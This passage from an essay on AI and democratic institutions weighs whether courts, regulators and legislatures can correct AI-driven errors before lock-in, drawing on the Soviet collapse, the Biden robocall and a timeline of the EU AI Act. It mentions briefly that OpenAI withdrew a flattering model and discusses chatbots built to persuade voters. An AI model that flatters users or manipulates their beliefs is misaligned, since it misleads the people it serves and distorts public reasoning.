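The essay gives several reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made it hard for untrustworthy strangers to manipulate people. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and most earlier fears about the decline of public reasoning turned out to be wrong. The essay also considers an AI assistant that people would trust more than their friends and allow to filter their information. It gives a 30 per cent chance that developers would be able to build one at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, though it calls such figures "very made-up numbers".

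A defender of institutions can reply that few social changes are irreversible, and that what looks like lock-in is usually a very long correction lag. The Communist Party controlled Soviet schools, newspapers and publishers for about seventy years, and the Soviet Union still collapsed in 1991. Dissidents copied banned books by hand, foreign radio stations broadcast into the country, and one of the Party's leaders began the reforms that ended its rule.

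The Soviet case is good evidence about governments that depend on people. Stalin needed teachers, censors and police officers, who could change their minds and would eventually die. A government that used AI to do their work would have fewer people who could turn against it. Even without AI, the government of North Korea has lasted since 1948. A lock-in can also be disastrous without being permanent, because a society that recovers after 200 years recovers too late for the generations who lived under it. Still, Soviet control of schools and the press was not enough to produce lock-in. Someone who expects AI to produce it has to explain which past means of recovery AI would remove.

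### Fast and slow institutions

Some institutions respond much faster than the historical lags suggest. Journalists can publish within hours, and courts and regulators can sometimes act within weeks. A company can act faster than courts and regulators, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within five days.

In January 2024 an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, working draft, March 2026). Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls also applied to AI-generated voices. This was quick for a regulator, but the primary had already taken place, two days after the calls. Italy's data protection authority also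 acted quickly. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy controls.

Both regulators could act quickly because legislators had already done the slower work of passing the laws they needed. The American restrictions came from a 1991 law, and the Italian order relied on a European privacy law from 2016. Fast institutions are good at enforcing existing standards, but they help less when the standard itself is wrong. The US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in a single case in 1927, and a faster ruling would not have corrected the error.

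Fast institutions can give slow ones more time. If they remove a share f of the error each year with almost no delay, the error's annual growth rate falls from r to r − f. Suppose an error would otherwise double every 10 years, or grow by about 6.9 per cent a year. Institutions with a 46-year delay can handle growth of at most about 2.2 per cent a year. If journalists, courts and regulators remove just under 5 per cent of the error each year, the slow institutions have a chance of controlling the rest.

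Fast responses also help against a steady push. According to *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014), a system with many different delays is stable if it would be stable with a single delay equal to their average. Suppose k is 0.1, and 70 per cent of the correction acts after 1 year and the rest after 46. The average delay is 14.5 years, just below the limit of 15.7, so the error settles. If all the correction took 46 years, the error would swing.

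AI could also slow the fast institutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which officials receive demands from the public, process them and report back their decisions. If an agency can read 1,000 comments a week but receives 1,100, its backlog after a year is 5,200 comments, and each new comment waits more than five weeks. Checking identities would not solve this if real people used AI to write more. Officials would also lose a rough guide to how much people care, because a long, well-argued letter would no longer take much effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that easier communication may also make new kinds of institutions possible, so AI could instead shorten the delay.

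### How long the EU AI Act has taken

The European Union's AI Act is one of the most ambitious AI laws, and its history shows how fast a legislature can move when it starts early. The table lists the Act's main dates alongside the general-purpose model OpenAI was offering at each one.

| Date | Stage | OpenAI's main model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
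| December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | GPT-3.5 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | Its bans start to apply | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | GPT-4o |
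| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5 series |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems start to apply | – |

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by fines, began five years and three months after it proposed the Act. That is much faster than any of the historical corrections, although the Act mostly addresses risks that people already agreed were bad. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations. The lag from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to enforcement is three years and eight months. According to the equation for self-reinforcing errors, errors could still be corrected with this delay if they take more than about two and a half years to double.

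The time between OpenAI's major models has shrunk, from 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 29 months before GPT-5 and 13 months before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a month after the Commission's powers took effect. These intervals are a poor measure of progress, because companies choose their own version numbers. They also don't measure how fast users' values change, since a new model may have the same biases as the old one. But regulators who spend two years investigating a model may reach their conclusions after most people have stopped using it.

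The EU's high-risk duties show that a legislature can also lengthen its own delay. They cover AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, and were due to apply to such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The change took effect only eight months later, on 27 July 2026, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It left the duties for election systems out of force while campaigns were starting to use persuasive chatbots, though a defender could call it a quick correction of an unrealistic deadline.

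Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for one side with mostly true claims would probably not break this rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the Act and similar frameworks focus on harm to individuals and offer few tools for assessing effects on institutions, such as what happens when many of them depend on the same model.

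The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a partial exception. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations. This brings large-scale persuasion to the Commission's attention. But the code describes strategic distortion of beliefs, which fits a propaganda campaign better than value drift.
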